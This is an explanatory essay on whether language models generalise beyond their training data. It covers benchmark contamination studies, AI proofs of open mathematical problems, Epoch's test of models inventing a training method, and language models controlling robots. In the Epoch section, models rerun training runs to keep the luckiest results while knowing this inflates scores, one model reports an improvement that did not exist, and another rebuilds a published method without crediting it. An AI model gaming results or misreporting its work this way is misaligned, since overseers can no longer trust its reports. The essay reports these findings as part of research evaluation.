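GPT-6 Astra had to work out the rules of the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar games it had been trained on. Most claims that a language model has gone beyond its training data are similarly hard to check. The data are too large for anyone to read, most companies keep them secret, and searching for the exact words of a test question misses paraphrases of it.

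Even people inside AI companies can mistake solutions a model has found in the literature for new ones. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Within days Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of Erdős's problems, pointed out that the model had only found solutions in published papers (Live in the Future, 2026).

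### Equivalent questions in the training data

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured the extent of *soft contamination*, the presence of *semantic duplicates* of test items in training data. They call a training item a semantic duplicate if it has the same algorithmic core or logical structure as a test item but different wording, so that learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. A more general problem that includes the test problem also counts.

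One example is an exercise in flattening a nested list, which turns [1, [2, [3]]] into [1, 2, 3]. The test's solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists and takes items off the end. A program in the training data does the same job by calling itself on every inner list. The two programs share almost no text, so an ordinary search would not match them.

The researchers chose Olmo 3, a model with 7 billion weights, because its training data is public. They took all the data from its later training stages and a random 1% of its pretraining text, about 260 gigabytes in total. A separate network converted each text into a list of numbers, placing similar texts close together. For each programming question, the researchers took the 100 closest texts from each of five datasets and had a Gemini model judge which were duplicates. A stronger Gemini model then rechecked those it flagged.

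A search of training data found duplicates of 75.9% of the problems in CodeForces, a collection of competitive programming tasks, and of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The filters that companies use to clean their data mostly look for shared strings of text, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. The true rates may be higher, because the search covered little of the pretraining text and the Gemini model used to identify duplicates missed about 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training problem was the more general one.

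The search also found that the data for Olmo 3's last training stage contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Olmo 3's developers had reported a score on those puzzles, and have since corrected the mistake.

The 100% figure for MBPP is less worrying than it sounds. Beginners can solve these exercises, and any large collection of code will include many programs that flatten a list. People also learn to program from the same exercises, which isn't considered cheating. The CodeForces figure is more surprising, although the easier problems were more likely to have duplicates. Neither figure measures how much the duplicates raise a model's score.

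### What training on equivalents changes

Spiesberger and colleagues split each test in half, trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and then gave it the original questions from both halves. If the score also rises on the other half, the model has learned something about that kind of question and not just individual answers. They also gave it a related test, and they call the result *shallow generalisation* if the gain reaches the other half but not the related test. This is close to what Chollet calls local generalisation.

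One of the tests, MuSR, consists of murder mysteries. A program builds each story from a diagram of facts, and the model has to decide which of two suspects is guilty. The researchers made duplicates by generating new stories from the same diagrams, sometimes after changing details that did not affect the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked solutions for Olmo 3 to imitate.

The table gives Olmo 3's accuracy. Where there was no extra training, one score covers the whole test.

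| Test | Extra training | Half with duplicates | Other half | Related test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic | Semantic duplicates (reworded) | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
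| MBPP | None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

The model gained about 20 points on murder mysteries it had never seen in any form. Training on texts merely similar to the mysteries left the score between 65% and 69%, so familiarity with the subject doesn't explain the gain. On the logic puzzles, rewording the duplicates removed most of the benefit, and duplicates that were also reordered and moved to new subjects lowered accuracy to 28%.

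Spiesberger and colleagues then tested a proportion of duplicates that they consider realistic. They estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP exercise, so they mixed four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries into a set of 10,000 training examples and trained Olmo 3 and two Qwen models on the mixture. After ten passes through the data, the three models were 10 to 11 points more accurate on the other 125 mysteries than models trained without duplicates.

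That dose is realistic only for tests as common as MBPP. The search had found no duplicates of the murder mysteries in Olmo 3's data. The three models also had a lot of room to improve, since they started between 50% and 56% and guessing between two suspects gives 50%. All three have between 7 and 9 billion weights, and the effect may differ in the much larger models that score highest on the benchmarks.

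The evidence that the gains don't carry over to related tests is weaker still. The related test for the mysteries was so hard that Olmo 3 scored 28%, against about 24% for guessing. The related test for the logic puzzles was ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to Chollet's puzzles despite its name, and few people would expect practice at logic puzzles to help with those. Only MBPP was paired with a closely matched test, a second set of short programming tasks called HumanEval. The gain from semantic duplicates did transfer to HumanEval, where the score rose from 55.3% to 67.0%. Spiesberger and colleagues report this and acknowledge that their controls are imperfect. Their study is good evidence that a high score can come partly from practice on equivalent questions, but it doesn't establish that such practice teaches nothing else.

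Training on test material can teach a real skill, so its effect on scores is hard to separate from learning. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) avoids this problem with 2,048 programming tasks that teach no general skill. Each task offers four values, and an arbitrary private key decides which one is right, so a model that has not seen the key can only guess. For each model, Singh trained two copies on the keys to different halves of the tasks, then compared the copies on the same task. Having seen the key raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of task. The gain was still 2.8 to 10.3 points after Singh reworded or restructured the tasks, so rewording a test doesn't remove the effect of contamination. Because the gain varies, finding a test item in the training data isn't enough to tell how much it raised a model's score.

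### Problems nobody had solved

Open problems avoid much of this uncertainty, because a solution that did not yet exist cannot have been in the training data. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Bloom signed the companion paper this time, and Quanta Magazine describes the argument as innovative because it drew on ideas from a distant branch of mathematics.

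On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results. Scott Aaronson, who co-wrote the theorem on rules that use few features, discusses them in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The best known is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, and a computer has checked a version of it. The conjecture is about lists of equations that each fix the difference between two unknowns, counted as on a clock with p hours. Even if some assignment satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

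Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. She texted him that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". In this field, a code is a redundant way of writing a solution that lets a checker test it by reading only a few symbols. Researchers had tried two standard codes, the long code and the Hadamard code, and got stuck with both.

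After several weeks of study with other experts, Moshkovitz described the innovation more calmly. In a talk abstract included in Aaronson's *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (2026), she names it "Hadamard with a noise test" and calls it a new code construction. So the model seems to have started from something familiar and built something that nobody had written down. Most mathematicians also work this way, as Gasarch (2026) points out in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* by joking that AI is "merely combining known ideas" while most mathematicians come up with new ones.

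Another of the 372 results is harder to explain as repetition of the training data. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could carry out any operation efficiently, given the right classical oracle (an imaginary device that answers yes-or-no questions instantly). OpenAI's model proved that it could. Aaronson writes that most experts had expected the opposite, so a model that only reproduced the prevailing opinion would have tried to prove the wrong answer.

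The origin of some of the other ideas is less clear. In September OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, sometimes break down, giving a fluid infinite speed. According to Scientific American, the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already seen a possible way to make such equations break down, and Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had used it, with help from Anthropic's models, to prove that the equations for frictionless fluids can break down too. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of their method. OpenAI denies this, and checking the proof by computer can't show who thought of its main idea.

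Companies also publish their successes more readily than their failures. When OpenAI announced an earlier batch of ten results, its researcher Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success (thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). Aaronson noticed that a well-known conjecture of his was missing from the October release and assumed that OpenAI had tried it. A month later, a startup using an internal Claude model announced a proof.

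One success refutes the claim that models can only return what is in their training data, and there are now many, from more than one company. Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that on 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs, with different bounds, of a conjecture about arithmetic circuits that had been open since the 1970s. But robustness depends on how often a system succeeds, which we can't calculate without knowing how many problems the models attempted.

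### Is a new theorem a new environment?

The rules of logic are the same for an open problem as for a textbook exercise. Zhang and colleagues distinguish an agent's goals from the rules under which it pursues them. Under that distinction, an open problem is a new task in a familiar environment, and one in which companies have trained their models heavily. The environment stays the same, unlike in the examples of the new hospital and the website whose buttons have changed.

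The results are much better evidence of compositional generalisation. In the "jump twice" test, a network had to combine two known words by a known rule. The Unique Games proof required a combination that experts had missed for two decades, and most combinations of known ideas don't produce a proof. Finding one that does is strong evidence that the system can apply the concepts involved outside the cases it learned them from.

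By Chollet's definition of intelligence, the proof shows great skill but does not show that the models learn efficiently. The generalisation difficulty is very high, since no training example contained the solution. But his formula divides by experience, and the models were trained on far more mathematics than any person could read.

Failed attempts also do unusually little harm in mathematics. A model can try thousands of approaches and discard those that fail, because errors in a proof are objective and a proof checker can often find them automatically. The wildlife classifier gets one attempt at each photograph and no feedback on its answer. A system could therefore solve open problems even if it is poor at judging which of its ideas will work in an unfamiliar field, as long as failed attempts do little harm and the check is reliable.

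### Inventing a training method

AI research is a useful comparison because models are trained on plenty of code and published research, so the field is familiar to them, but testing new ideas takes slow, expensive and noisy experiments. The research group Epoch AI tested whether models could make a discovery under these conditions. It asked two models to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 hours on GPUs, the chips used for AI, and no internet access.

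Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, so they could not have recalled the method from it. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training. At equal running times it achieved 15%, apparently by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 reported an improvement, but its technique produced none.

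Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results, and their records show that they recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A proof checker would have rejected an argument that only appeared to work, but here people had to find the problem by reading each submission.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without mentioning it, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and abandoned the attempt after several bad results. Neither matched the original, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper. The models therefore fell short not only because they lacked ideas but also because they had trouble making a known idea work, which is a failure of execution more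 than of transfer.

Epoch set a high standard by comparing each model's attempt with SDPO, a published success and one of the better ideas of a whole research community, rather than with what a typical researcher would achieve in the same time. SDPO is also a single example, and a different method might have been easier or harder to rediscover. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a similar result on more routine work. Epoch tried six models on its own everyday tasks, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

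### Putting a language model in charge of a robot

Controlling a body is further from reading and writing text. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model gets five practice episodes and keeps only the notes and code it writes. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes that differ in room, lighting, layout and details such as the melody it has to play.

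The design combines two meanings of "new environment". The change of room tests robustness, and the short practice tests how quickly a model can learn a task it may have had little preparation for. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

These averages hide large differences between tasks. Astra was perfect at playing the toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart, and it succeeded in 31 of the 70 episodes of the other seven tasks. Every model could walk the robot to a goal, but none could reliably load a dishwasher. In 90 episodes across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the rack. No laundry ended up in the washing machine. The models lacked the skill of handling dishes and cloth, and five practice episodes weren't enough to learn it. A change of room can't explain these failures, because the models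 coped with new rooms when playing a melody.

A simulated robot contest called RoboColiseum showed the same division. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that four leading language models followed instructions and judged positions better than specialised robot controllers, but all four lost to one such controller at complex movements such as opening doors and pouring. Noise in the camera image lowered every model's score.

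In that contest, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. When the testers added a hint to hold the pot by its handles, the model lifted it steadily with both hands. This failure bears directly on general concept use, because the model's training text must have described people lifting pots by the handles many times, yet the model did not apply that knowledge until the testers gave it the hint.

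Scores on real-robot tasks are rising quickly. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports a test of 16 tasks on real two-armed robots, where GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, in 41.2%. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks two language models above every controller designed for robots, but adds that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

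### What the uneven results imply for each view

If robustness is only an engineering goal, models should be strongest where companies have plenty of data and an easy way to check answers, and they largely are. Proofs meet both conditions, but training experiments are hard to check, and written text contains little information about how a wet plate feels in the hand. This view would also explain Sutskever's complaint that models generalise worse than people, who can, for example, load any dishwasher once they have loaded one.

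The Unique Games proof is harder to explain on this view, because no company could have collected examples of a code that did not exist. Defenders of the view can answer that the data covered the field's methods, though not the result. But this is a much weaker sense of "covered" than the one that applies to the accountants' and analysts' work Patel had in mind, where the training data contain the task itself. If any success counts as covered once it has happened, the view makes no predictions. The robot rankings are also hard to explain on this view, since general models have overtaken systems built for the job.

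Those rankings and the proofs fit the view that broadly applicable concepts carry over from one domain to another. The cooking pot and the SDPO experiments are harder to explain on that view. A model with a fully general concept of a handle should not need a hint to use one, and a model that can find a new code in a field where experts were stuck should be able to reproduce a training method from a paper. The concepts may be general within mathematics and language but not connected to movement or to running experiments, in which case they would transfer between problems but not between kinds of environment.

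With an open-data model such as Olmo 3, researchers could measure how far each test question is from the training data before asking it, then plot accuracy against that distance while holding difficulty constant. The more steeply accuracy fell, the stronger the evidence would be that models depend on having seen similar examples rather than on general concepts. For robots, it would be most useful to know how GPT-6.2 Astra doubled its predecessor's score. If the gain came from better training on text, code and images, then skill learned in one kind of environment has carried over to a very different one, whereas if OpenAI added a great deal of robot data, the improvement is ordinary engineering.
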